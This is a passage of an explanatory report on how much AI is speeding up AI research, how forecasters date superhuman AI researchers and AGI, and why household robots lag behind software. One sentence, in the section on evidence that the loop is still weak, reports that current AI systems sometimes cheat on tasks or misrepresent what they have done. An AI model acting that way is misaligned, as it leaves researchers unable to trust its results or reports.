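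None of these figures measures the speed of research. Suppose an engineer used to spend an hour writing a program. Now Claude writes it in a moment, and she spends fifty minutes checking it. Claude writes 100 percent of the code, but the job takes only a sixth less time. Similarly, 5.7 days of AI work may include many attempts that researchers throw away.

In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the system and choose the research priorities. Help Net Security (2026) reports in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* that more than half of the system's successful four-to-eight-hour tasks still needed human intervention. A system that needs this much help can save a researcher a lot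 of time, but it can't run the self-improvement loop by itself.

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". In September, its system card for Claude Opus 5.5 reported no sustained doubling of the pace of progress due to AI, although thezvi reports that it put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more. On 2 November, the company said in a stock-market filing that it might soon meet the threshold. After reading her colleagues' study, Ajeya Cotra of METR thought Anthropic had already crossed it. On 5 November, McCandlish promised that the company would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, including where it stood against the policy.

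The results for Anthropic may not apply to its competitors. *My picture of the present in AI* suggests that AI speeds up engineering more at Anthropic than at OpenAI, and substantially more at OpenAI than at Google DeepMind.

### Why a faster programmer is not a faster laboratory

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers each produced eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did before AI wrote much of the code. The company calls this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain" because line counts measure quantity, not quality.

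Programming is also only part of the job. Suppose a researcher spends half her time writing code and the other half choosing experiments, interpreting results and talking to colleagues. If AI makes the coding eight times as fast and nothing else changes, a ten-hour project takes about 5.6 hours, so she works about 1.8 times as fast. Even if coding took no time at all, she would work only twice as fast. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law.

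Pistillo and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude's sessions spend about 80 percent of their time waiting for a person to respond. Without the waits, a session could finish in as little as a fifth of the time. The research wouldn't necessarily speed up as much, because one person may run several sessions at once, and some of the waiting gives people time to notice mistakes.

Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, nevertheless thought the eightfold increase implied a large gain. Assuming each line of code was as useful as before, he found that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's total output under every standard economic model he considered. A reader's comment on Kwa's note helps explain why. If every project needed fixed amounts of coding and other work, the researcher in the example could at most have doubled her output of code. An eightfold increase suggests that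 she can use extra code to replace some of her other work, such as by testing many ideas instead of thinking hard about which few to test. Under one common formula, when coding takes half of a researcher's time, output rises with the square root of coding speed, so an eightfold increase multiplies output by 2.8.

The increase may also be because AI writes longer programs and people write more code they don't need, in which case the gain could be much smaller. Kwa presented the conclusion as his own opinion and noted that others at METR disagreed.

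Making each researcher 2.8 times as productive still doesn't make the laboratory 2.8 times as fast, because its progress also depends on computing power. With the weights that Ho and Whitfill used for OpenAI, two thirds for computing and one third for staff, the laboratory's research input rises by only

2.8^(1/3) ≈ 1.4

and some of that is lost when researchers duplicate one another's work.

Anthropic's employees gave much higher numbers in informal polls. Those with access to the most capable internal model estimated on average that AI made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered these polls very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and an individual's productivity gain isn't the same as the company's. Even if the answers were accurate, the same formula would turn a twelvefold gain for staff into a factor of 2.3 for the laboratory, close to METR's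 overall estimate.

Polls like this are also easy to misread. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* examines an earlier claim of a fourfold gain. Taken literally, the claim would mean that AI helps as much as making every technical employee four times faster at all their work, including meetings and thinking. The author considered this very unlikely.

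METR has other reasons to distrust such answers. In May, METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample and the coarseness and framing of its questions. In METR's own survey (2026), people typically believed AI made them three times as fast but raised the value of their work by only 1.4 to 2 times. METR's staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group, perhaps because they knew how often people overestimate the benefit.

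The controlled trials that should settle the question have become hard to run. METR found in one trial that the AI tools of early 2025 slowed down experienced programmers on open-source projects. More recent tools speed programmers up, according to METR (2026), but some programmers declined to join the follow-up study or left some of their work out of it. The true speedup was therefore probably larger than the measured one, and METR now considers the method unreliable.

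### Evidence that the loop is still weak

Speeding up engineering is easier than replacing researchers. In two case studies for *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 research questions from unpublished work for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. Repeating one of the studies with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced a similar outcome. Two cases can't establish how often agents fail, but they show that an agent may complete every step of a project without producing research an expert would accept.

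One success, cited by Chan and colleagues, is an automated system that generated ideas, ran experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading conference. AI systems have also found better solutions to an AI safety problem than human experts did. But workshops usually have lower standards than the main conference, and the safety problem was one well-defined task. Current systems sometimes cheat on tasks or misrepresent what they have done, so someone has to check their results.

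In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Ramez Naam (2026) questioned whether the laboratories' data showed any take-off. He read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. METR's study came two months later and used internal data that Naam couldn't have seen. It is therefore better evidence about Anthropic, but it has little bearing on his point about OpenAI.

AI can also speed up research without starting a self-sustaining loop. Progress keeps accelerating only if each improvement in AI adds enough research effort to make up for ideas getting harder to find. As long as people and experiments supply much of that effort, better AI raises only part of it. With the values of λ and β that Chan and colleagues used, and the same kind of weighting as above, AI labour would need a weight of about 72 percent in research input before progress accelerated by itself. AI labour can never reach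 that level if computing for experiments keeps a weight of two thirds.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill presented for METR, found that these feedback loops were still too weak to sustain themselves. Both also worked on the Anthropic study, and the two results are compatible, since AI could double the pace of research once and then add little more. In September, Chan and colleagues also judged that productivity gains were below the threshold for an intelligence explosion, but that newer systems were probably approaching it.

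### Four brakes

METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck that would stop further progress at Anthropic in the next twelve months. It isn't confident about this, because its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the study. Anthropic removed the detailed analysis from the published version, so most of the public evidence comes from other sources. Chan and colleagues discuss four things that could slow progress, besides the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

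Computing power for experiments may be the most important limit on how much AI can speed up AI research. Researchers can't tell whether a new training method works until they try it, and a method that helps a small model may fail in a large one. Suppose a laboratory has enough chips for 100 tests a year, each a hundredth of the size of its largest training run. If its largest runs become ten times bigger and the tests must grow in proportion, the same chips allow only ten tests. A million artificial researchers would then spend most of their time waiting, and running them would also take chips. In an interview that Pistillo and colleagues cite, Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, said that a company with all the most brilliant people in the world but a hundredth of the computing power would probably make less progress than today.

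The limited data suggest that AI can't cause an intelligence explosion through software alone if experiments have to grow in step with the largest training runs. It is unclear whether they do. Researchers can already predict some things about large models from very small ones, and better prediction methods would let them learn more from small tests. AI might help find such methods, which would ease this limit on its own progress.

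Data limits AI progress because models learn from examples, and people can produce new text only so fast. Chan and colleagues report that internet data is on course to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the present rate of progress. People may also be unable to write useful examples for systems that are better than they are. In mathematics and programming, companies have partly avoided the problem by letting a model make many attempts and learn from those that succeed. This works when a computer can check the answer quickly, as it often can in AI research. Progress there might therefore continue after progress in subjects such as medicine has slowed.

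Amdahl's law implies that tasks that are hard to automate become more important as AI takes over the rest. Deciding which questions are worth studying may be one such task. In a recent Anthropic project, AI agents designed every experiment, and choosing the direction was the only important job left to a human. AI systems can sometimes predict better than experts which ideas will succeed, so this task may soon be automated too.

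Reliability is less of an obstacle in AI research than in many other jobs. *My picture of the present in AI* argues that much of this research can tolerate unreliable or poorly understood code, because researchers usually experiment in small, fairly self-contained projects. In a model by Davidson and colleagues that includes both software and hardware research, automation could in principle cause an explosion despite such bottlenecks if it advances quickly enough. But nobody has good data on which tasks will stay difficult, or on how much they would slow down the rest.

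Long training runs limit how quickly one generation of models can follow another. A large run can last three months or more. If a company needs another three months to design each new model, and AI makes the design work ten times as fast, the whole cycle shrinks from six months to 3.3, which is less than twice as fast. More researchers can't shorten the run unless they find a more efficient way to train.

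Companies can avoid part of the delay by continuing to improve a model after its main training run and by using more efficient methods that let a new model reach the same ability with less training. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic completed training runs for three unreleased models in July, August–September and September–October 2026. The gaps between completions are shorter than three months, perhaps because the runs overlapped or because the company gave existing models more training. Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence of how much such methods can speed up the cycle.

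## The dates forecasters give, and how they arrive at them

In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a small American forecasting group, predicted that AI would be able to take over AI research from people in 2027. About half a year earlier, an expert panel's median forecast for AGI was 2050. These forecasts date different events and use different methods. Some forecasters extend a measurable trend, some simulate how AI might automate research, and some collect many people's opinions.

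### Extending a measured trend

Forecasters most often extend the trend in METR's time horizon. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, define it as the time people typically take to do tasks that an AI completes with a 50 percent success rate. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has the AI attempt the same ones. The AI fails more often on longer tasks, so METR fits a curve of success against human working time and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50 percent. A company can't trust an AI with a 12-hour horizon to do a 12-hour job, because the AI will fail about half of such jobs.

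*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, had a horizon of about 30 seconds. GPT-4 reached 4 minutes in March 2023, GPT-5 reached 3 hours in August 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in February 2026. METR originally estimated that the horizon doubled every seven months. *METR Time Horizons* puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, or a doubling in less than four months. It predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of spending on computing.

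To turn the trend into a date, a forecaster has to choose the horizon at which AI could replace programmers. Suppose it is one working year, or 2,000 hours. Starting from Opus 4.6, the horizon has to double 7.4 times:

| Assumption | Date reached |
|---|---|
| Doubles every 4 months | mid-2028 |
| Doubles every 7 months | mid-2030 |
| Doubles every 4 months, but the job needs three working years | early 2029 |
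| First doubling takes 4 months, each later one 10 percent less | late 2027 |

Under the last assumption the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months, like the hyperbolas that von Foerster and Kremer fitted to population.

The starting point is uncertain too. METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon runs from 5 to 66 hours, a gap of nearly four doublings, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the test. The horizon also depends heavily on the required success rate. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50 percent success, but only 27 minutes at 80 percent.

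In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that the tasks are too unlike real work. A computer can score all of them automatically, none involves working with other AI agents, and very few penalize mistakes. He also objects that METR timed a small and biased sample of people. METR has addressed part of this criticism. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated the measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The new version includes longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

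In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses companies' internal data to calculate that AI succeeds 80 percent of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates based on METR's test are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so it would delay a forecast by less than two years if real-world performance improved at METR's pace, but Naam argues that it improves much more slowly.

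A November update to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), however, suggests progress rather than stagnation. From March to October, the estimated success rate rose from 23 to 46 percent on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours. This progress and the apparent stagnation can both be right if AI is getting better at long tasks but still fails many short ones for reasons unrelated to their length. Those failures matter for forecasting when AI can work without human involvement.

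We can describe progress as exponential only if we have a scale on which each added unit always means the same amount of improvement, as a degree does for temperature. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that AI capability has no such scale. If he is right, METR's trend can give a date for a 2,000-hour horizon, but forecasters must judge separately whether an AI with that horizon could run a research laboratory.

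### Simulating the automation of research

The AI Futures Project simulates how AI takes over research work. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, first explain a simple version that needs only three numbers. It starts from coding uplift, the number of times faster that AI makes a company's software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so the model extends the amount above 1. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, estimated in August that:

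- the present uplift was 2;
- the amount above 1 doubled every five months;
- uplift would have to reach 20 before AI could replace the engineers.

The amount above 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028.

The present uplift is hard to measure. METR's follow-up trial found an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2 times, which is probably an underestimate, while Anthropic's staff reported an average of 4 times. Starting from 1.2 instead of 2 delays the date by a year, to May 2029, and starting from 4 brings it forward to September 2027. The assumption that the amount above 1 keeps doubling every five months matters more, and it is based partly on staff surveys covering seven months.

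In the full simulation, AI does a growing share of the coding as it becomes more capable. This speeds up research, which produces more capable AI. AI also gradually acquires research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments are worth running. The forecasters run the simulation many times, drawing the inputs from ranges they consider plausible, and count how often AI reaches a milestone by each date.

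The simulation can be wrong because it leaves something out. Until August, it did not account for the time needed to retrain a model after researchers find a better method. It still has no separate limit for data and leaves out AI's effect on chip design and production. The forecasters therefore adjust the results by judgement. According to the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Brendan Halstead reduced the model's 70 percent chance of full coding automation by January 2030 to 60 percent because he thought it was overconfident.

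Kokotajlo became somewhat more confident because methods based on uplift, time horizons and company revenue gave him nearly the same date. But he had guessed the inputs for all three himself, and the authors concede in the update that they may have been subconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views.

### AI 2027 and its revisions

*AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, is a story in which AI automates coding in early 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year. The title gives Kokotajlo's modal year, the one he thought most likely, according to *Introducing AI 2027*, a post by one of the co-authors on Astral Codex Ten. Many readers took it as the group's central forecast, but Kokotajlo's median, the date by which he gave the event a 50 percent chance, was already 2028, and the others' medians were later. The post therefore suggested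 reading the story as an unusually fast scenario, at about the 80th percentile for speed.

The project has changed its forecast dates several times, and has also changed which event it forecasts. An "automated coder" is an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A superhuman AI researcher is an AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers working without AI.

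| Published | Event | Kokotajlo's median | Eli Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion (Kokotajlo), superhuman coder (Lifland) | 2028 | 2030 |
| December 2025 | Automated coder | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

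Lifland and Jurkovic's original *Timelines Forecast* (2025) assumed no catastrophe, no deliberate slowdown and no serious disruption of supply chains. Lifland corrected it in May 2025 after feedback, which made the dates somewhat later. In December the AI Futures Project replaced it with the *AI Futures Model* (2025), which put full coding automation three to five years later, largely because the group now expected AI to speed up research less before it could automate all the coding. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’, expert warns* reports that Kokotajlo also said events were moving somewhat more slowly than in the story. The new model predicted superintelligence in 2034.

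By April 2026 the dates were moving earlier again. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) gave four reasons in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. They had adopted METR's revised test, added results from new models, and shortened their estimates of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5. Kokotajlo had also lowered the horizon he thought an automated coder would need, at 80 percent success, from three years to one, based on his favorable impression of Opus 4.6 rather than a measurement. With a four-month doubling time, that last change moves the forecast about six months earlier.

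The August update changed the dates only slightly. It estimated that events were moving at 70 to 90 percent of the speed described in *AI 2027*. It also specified that the forecasts now assumed progress as fast as technically feasible. Some authors had not assumed this before, so the August dates are not fully comparable with the earlier ones.

The big change in the forecasts came in November, after METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI's contribution was five months ahead of the story. They all now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless someone deliberately slowed development by a substantial amount. Kokotajlo had previously put the chance of this happening before 2029 at 50 percent,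 and Lifland's median had been about 2030.

They tried several methods. Extending recent improvements in research taste gave July or September 2027, extending Anthropic's automation levels gave late 2027, and extending its employees' reported productivity gains gave mid-2028. The full simulation gave February 2027, but only after the authors discarded every run that didn't match METR's estimate. In August, even Kokotajlo's version had given less than a 4 percent chance of such a large speed-up by November. The remaining runs are therefore unusual, and they come from a model that had just predicted poorly. The authors looked for the error but reached no firm conclusion.

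The December and November revisions both depended heavily on the estimate of how much AI speeds up research before it can do all of it. That estimate fell in 2025, then rose sharply in 2026 based on a study whose best evidence Anthropic had removed. METR would not have been surprised by an overall speed-up of only 1.3. If AI caused 80 percent of that increase, it would have contributed a factor of about 1.2, which would give much less reason to move a date by years. thezvi considers a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 possible but less than 50 percent likely, and worries that some people now treat superintelligence in that year as the baseline.

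### Asking experts and forecasters

Surveys give later dates. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026 by the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict. The institute questioned a panel of experts and superforecasters, people with an excellent record in earlier forecasting contests. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace and colleagues, 2024) reports a late 2023 survey by AI Impacts, a research group, of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. On the website Metaculus, anyone can enter a forecast and revise it later. The Metaculus dates below are from July 2026.

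| Source | What it dates | Median | Spread | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI that a company would choose over its best human researchers | 2027 | July 2027 to mid-2028 across the simple methods | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues, August 2026 (Lifland's own forecast) | AI that a company would choose over its software engineers | January 2030 | June 2027 to October 2070 (10th to 90th percentile) | Progress as fast as technically feasible |
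| Metaculus | "Weakly general" AI | August 2028 | median only | None |
| Metaculus | First general AI system | October 2032 | median only | None |
| Forecasting Research Institute | AI better than 90 percent of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 (experts), 2047 (superforecasters) | 20 percent chance of no AGI before 2100 | AGI arrives before 2100 |
| AI Impacts | Machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 | 10 percent chance by 2027 | No major disruption to science |
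| AI Impacts | Machines that could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people | 2116 | 10 percent chance by 2037 | No major disruption to science |

The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts when AGI would arrive, assuming it arrives before 2100, and the median answer was 2050. The median expert gave AGI an 80 percent chance of arriving before 2100. Together, these answers imply about a 40 percent chance by 2050, so the date by which AGI is more likely than not would be later.

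The wording of a question can matter more than who answers it. AI Impacts asked the same population when machines would be able to do all tasks and when they would be able to do all occupations, and the median answers were 69 years apart. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that could do every task could presumably do every occupation. The respondents may have thought of different obstacles when they imagined a whole job, but the gap suggests that many had no settled forecast. The forecasts for Metaculus's two questions also differ, by four years. The easier question requires a system to pass tests of conversation, language and mathematics and to play a video game. The harder one also requires it to assemble a complicated model car, so that date depends on robotics.

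Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, uses a different milestone, an AI that trains a more powerful successor with no human involvement. The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans* reports that he gives this a 30 percent chance by 2027 and about 60 percent by the end of 2028. A company might have such a system while AI was still worse than a good lawyer at legal work, so Clark's forecast could come true and the expert panel could still be right about 2050.

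Differing definitions explain only part of the disagreement. Lifland and colleagues also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. That milestone is roughly as demanding as the panel's definition, yet the dates are still about two decades apart. Beyond definitions, the forecasters disagree mainly about whether automated research would quickly lead to AI that can do everything else. Survey timing also explains some of the gap, because the panel answered before METR's study and the AI Impacts respondents answered before reasoning models existed.

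### How long adoption takes

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that even very capable AI will take decades to transform the economy. They distinguish between inventing a method, developing useful products, and changing how people and organisations work, which takes further time. For example, factory owners gained little at first when they replaced a steam engine with an electric motor. Large gains came about forty years later, after they had redesigned buildings and production lines around many small motors.

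Safety concerns slow adoption further, since a hospital can't let a program make risky decisions just because it did well in a test. Narayanan and Kapoor also point out that quick uptake may not mean heavy use. In one American survey, 40 percent of adults had used generative AI, but it assisted with only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours.

Adoption can be slow even if AI improves quickly. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) estimates that if AI progress stopped today, institutions and labour markets would still need more than a decade to absorb the systems already in use. Someone could therefore accept the AI Futures Project's date for a superhuman AI researcher and still expect most workplaces in 2035 to look much as they do now.

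Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, replied in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) that people have already started using AI without waiting for their institutions to adopt it, as when a doctor or lawyer consults a chatbot. A second reply, more important for an intelligence explosion, is that the feedback loop runs inside a few AI companies, which adopt their own tools immediately and don't need hospitals or factories to change. If the loop produces AI that can do a whole job, an employer may be able to hire it much like a new worker, without first redesigning the business.

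That reply works for research on computers but is weaker for the rest of the economy, where customers, laws and equipment also have to change. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), written by people from both camps, accepts that AI will behave like a normal technology until it reaches a strong form of AGI, and that it would stop being normal if such a system came into use soon. The two camps disagree largely about whether that system is close.

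### How well such forecasts have done

A popular explanation for early dates is that forecasters want to live to see the event. In 1993 Pattie Maes, a computer scientist at MIT, collected public predictions of when people would be able to upload their minds to computers. She noticed that the dates fell around each predictor's seventieth birthday. The writer Kevin Kelly later turned this into the Maes-Garreau law, which holds that people place favourable predictions about future technology at the latest date they could still be alive.

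Maes's evidence came from a small group of colleagues. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala tested the idea properly in *How We're Predicting AI — or Failing to* (2012), using 95 dated predictions of human-level AI. Many of the dates fell well before or well after the end of the predictor's expected life, so the law did not hold. Armstrong and Sotala did find that more than a third of the predictions put AI 15 to 25 years away. Vinge's thirty-year forecast was slightly longer than that. Kurzweil will be 81 in 2029 and 97 in 2045, so his dates fit the law if he lives as long as he hopes. But wishing to live long enough can't explain why forecasters decades younger than seventy now give dates only a year or two away, especially when they dread the outcome.

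Several recent forecasts have underestimated the speed of AI progress. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters gave a 2.3 percent chance that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave 8.6 percent. OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced gold-medal scores in July 2025. Between the 2022 and 2023 AI Impacts surveys, the median date for machines doing every task moved 13 years earlier. thezvi notes that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up AI research by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, and that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration.

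Other forecasts have predicted faster progress than occurred. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* reports that in February 2026 the *AI 2027* team estimated progress at about two thirds of the pace in their story. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* also says forecasters overestimated that year's progress, though it cautions against concluding much from this about forecasters as a group. People who expected human-level AI before 2030 also tended to predict faster gains on tests, so short-term results provide some evidence about who is right.

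The AI Futures Project's latest forecast will be easier to check than most, because 2027 ends soon. But it is conditional on companies and governments not deliberately slowing development. If either does so before then, the absence of a superhuman AI researcher won't show that the forecasters were wrong.

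## What robots can do, and why they lag behind software

Most of the dates in the previous section are for work done on a computer, and robots are further behind. In one of the strongest household tests of 2026, a humanoid robot finished its chores in a little over half of its attempts, and its maker had chosen the homes and the rules. Some roboticists expect the lag to last for decades, because robots lack a sense of touch, durable hands and most of the training data they need. Others think data is the main thing missing, and that companies and better AI can supply it within a few years.

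### Moravec's paradox

In 1988 Moravec wrote that it is comparatively easy to make a computer perform like an adult on intelligence tests or at checkers, but difficult or impossible to give it the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. Other researchers, including Rodney Brooks and Marvin Minsky, noticed the same thing in the 1980s, and the observation became known as Moravec's paradox.

The usual explanation for why robots lag behind software is evolutionary. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and those that did it badly left fewer descendants, so our brains are extremely good at both. Abstract reasoning is much newer, and evolution has had little time to improve it. Algebra feels harder than walking because we are worse at it, not because it is more complicated. Minsky added that we are least aware of what our minds do best. For example, nobody can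 write down how they catch a slipping cup the way a mathematician can write down the steps of a proof.

This explains why programmers struggled when they had to spell out every step for the machine, but it explains less about today's systems, which learn from examples. Language models learn from the enormous amount of reasoning people have written down, but hardly anyone has recorded the forces their fingers apply. If this missing data is the main cause of the lag, paying for more recordings can fix it, but recordings will help less if movement is also harder to learn than reasoning.

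### How a robot learns to move

Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) describe a current design in *π0.7*, a report on a robot model from the San Francisco company Physical Intelligence. The developers started with a Google model that could already interpret pictures and text, and added a smaller network that produces movements. The model could therefore recognise a shirt before it had learned anything about folding one. At each moment it receives:

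- images from up to four cameras, including one on each wrist, with a few earlier frames from each;
- the positions of the robot's joints;
- an instruction, such as "clean up the kitchen", and usually the next step, such as "open the fridge door".

The model outputs a plan of 50 small movements, which covers one second on most of the company's robots. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25, and then the model makes a new plan from new observations.

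During training, the developers adjust the model to make the movements in their recordings as probable as possible. In symbols, they maximise the average of

log *p*(next movements | images, joint positions, instruction)

over all the recordings. The model learns to predict what the demonstrator did next, much as a language model learns to predict the next word.

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at Berkeley, discusses most of the sources of these recordings in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap”* (2025).

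| Source | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| People steering robots by remote control | Matches camera images with exact motor commands | Slow, and needs skilled operators |
| Video of people | Covers a huge variety of tasks and homes | Contains no motor commands, and exact finger movements are hard to recover |
| Simulation | Gives almost unlimited practice without breakages | Models contact and friction poorly |
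| Trial and error on real robots | Improves speed and reliability | Every attempt takes real time |

Simulation works well for flying, walking and even backflips, but badly for handling objects, where an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water. A robot that performs impressive acrobatics can therefore still be unable to wash dishes.

Physical Intelligence also trains on failed and clumsy attempts. Mixing these with good ones without labels would teach the model a poor average of the two, so Ai and colleagues labelled recordings with their speed, their quality from 1 to 5, and any mistakes. When the robot is running, they ask the model for quality 5 and no mistakes.

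### Folding a shirt

Physical Intelligence recorded most of its folding data on a pair of small, light robot arms. For one test, it moved its model, π0.7, to two larger industrial arms, on which nobody had recorded any laundry folding. A shirt lay flat on a table. At least every four seconds, a second AI model drew a picture of how the scene should look a few seconds later, and π0.7 planned movements to produce that scene.

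π0.7 did more than copy the recorded movements. Human operators using the small arms had often tilted the gripper to press the cloth against the table, but with the large arms π0.7 gripped the cloth from straight above, a grip that suited those arms better.

The robot succeeded in 80 percent of its attempts. Ten of the company's most experienced operators steered the same arms by remote control, with three attempts each and no practice, and succeeded 80.6 percent of the time. With only thirty attempts, their true success rate could be anywhere from about 60 to 90 percent. Remote control is also a low standard, since the same people could presumably fold a shirt by hand almost every time.

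π0.7's design makes some failures likely. The model gets no information from touch, so if a gripper picks up one layer of cloth instead of two, it can detect the mistake only when the shirt looks wrong, and the arm may be blocking the view. A small mistake can also leave the cloth in a shape that no demonstrator produced, so the training data has no example of what to do next. Training on failed attempts helps because they contain more of those shapes.

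Ai and colleagues report success rates often above 90 percent on tasks in the training data, and between 60 and 80 percent on new tasks or new combinations of task and robot. It is hard to tell which tasks are new. The company's best-known example is a robot that puts a sweet potato into an air fryer, a task it had collected no data for. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* notes that a public dataset used in training shows another robot opening an air fryer and putting a bottle inside.

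Exame's *Startup cria robô capaz de realizar tarefas sem programação prévia* (2026) reports that the robot succeeded at the air-fryer task 5 percent of the time without guidance and 95 percent when a person gave instructions. Apparently, the robot could make the movements but couldn't put them in the right order, which is the easier problem to fix. When Ai and colleagues trained a second model on the human instructions for several such tasks, it guided the robot about as well as the person had.

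### What the 2026 tests found

Figure, a Californian company that makes humanoid robots, published the results of a larger test in September 2026. It rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and sent in robots running its new model, Helix 2.5, to put toys in a basket, fold towels and make beds. Леви, in *Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении*, reports 237 successes in 420 attempts, or 56 percent. A version that hadn't first learned from videos of people succeeded in only 8.3 percent of attempts, though most reports give the figure as 9 percent.

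The robot got no credit for finishing part of a task, so it had to collect all 13 to 15 toys, according to Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026). It had up to a minute for each toy and three minutes for each towel, and an attempt failed if a person had to step in for safety. Figure set these rules in advance, and the people who compared the two versions didn't know which was which.

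The homes and objects were new to the robot, but 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”* explains that Figure had already trained it to do all three chores in other places. The result therefore shows that the robot can do a familiar chore in an unfamiliar house, which was very difficult for earlier home robots, but not that it can learn a new chore there.

The robot's speed varied a lot between tasks. In the videos that 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026) describes, it tidied a room in about a minute and a half, close to what a person might need. It took more than five minutes to fold four towels, which most people would do in about one.

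A test like this is much better evidence than a promotional video, which a company can reshoot until the robot succeeds and then speed up. One customer demonstration in Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) plays at double speed, according to its caption. But Figure still chose the chores, homes and time limits for its test, and Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* notes that the results have had no independent peer review. Figure itself warns that general humanoid robotics remains unsolved, according to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*.

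Robots have a longer record in places where the job stays the same. Market Business News reports that an earlier Figure robot moved more than 90,000 metal parts in about 1,250 hours at a BMW factory in 2025, or roughly one every 50 seconds. It repeated one movement behind barriers and partitions that BMW added for safety, which makes it closer to an ordinary industrial robot than to a household robot.

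Outside testers rate the robots lower than the manufacturers do. *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), by Playground, which sells evaluations and doesn't make the robots, compares models from many developers across several benchmarks. In November, the best language model on one benchmark with real robots fully finished one in ten of the hardest tasks. Each completed task took about 30 minutes and cost about $115. These figures seem to include the failed attempts. If so, a single attempt takes about three minutes and costs less than $12, and the totals are high because nine in ten attempts fail.

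### Why 99 percent is not enough

Household chores and factory jobs consist of many small steps, and one serious mistake can spoil the whole job. If a robot succeeds at each step 99 percent of the time, and every step has to work, its chance of getting through 100 steps is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

| Success at each step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 percent | 60 percent | 0.6 percent | practically zero |
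| 99 percent | 90 percent | 37 percent | practically zero |
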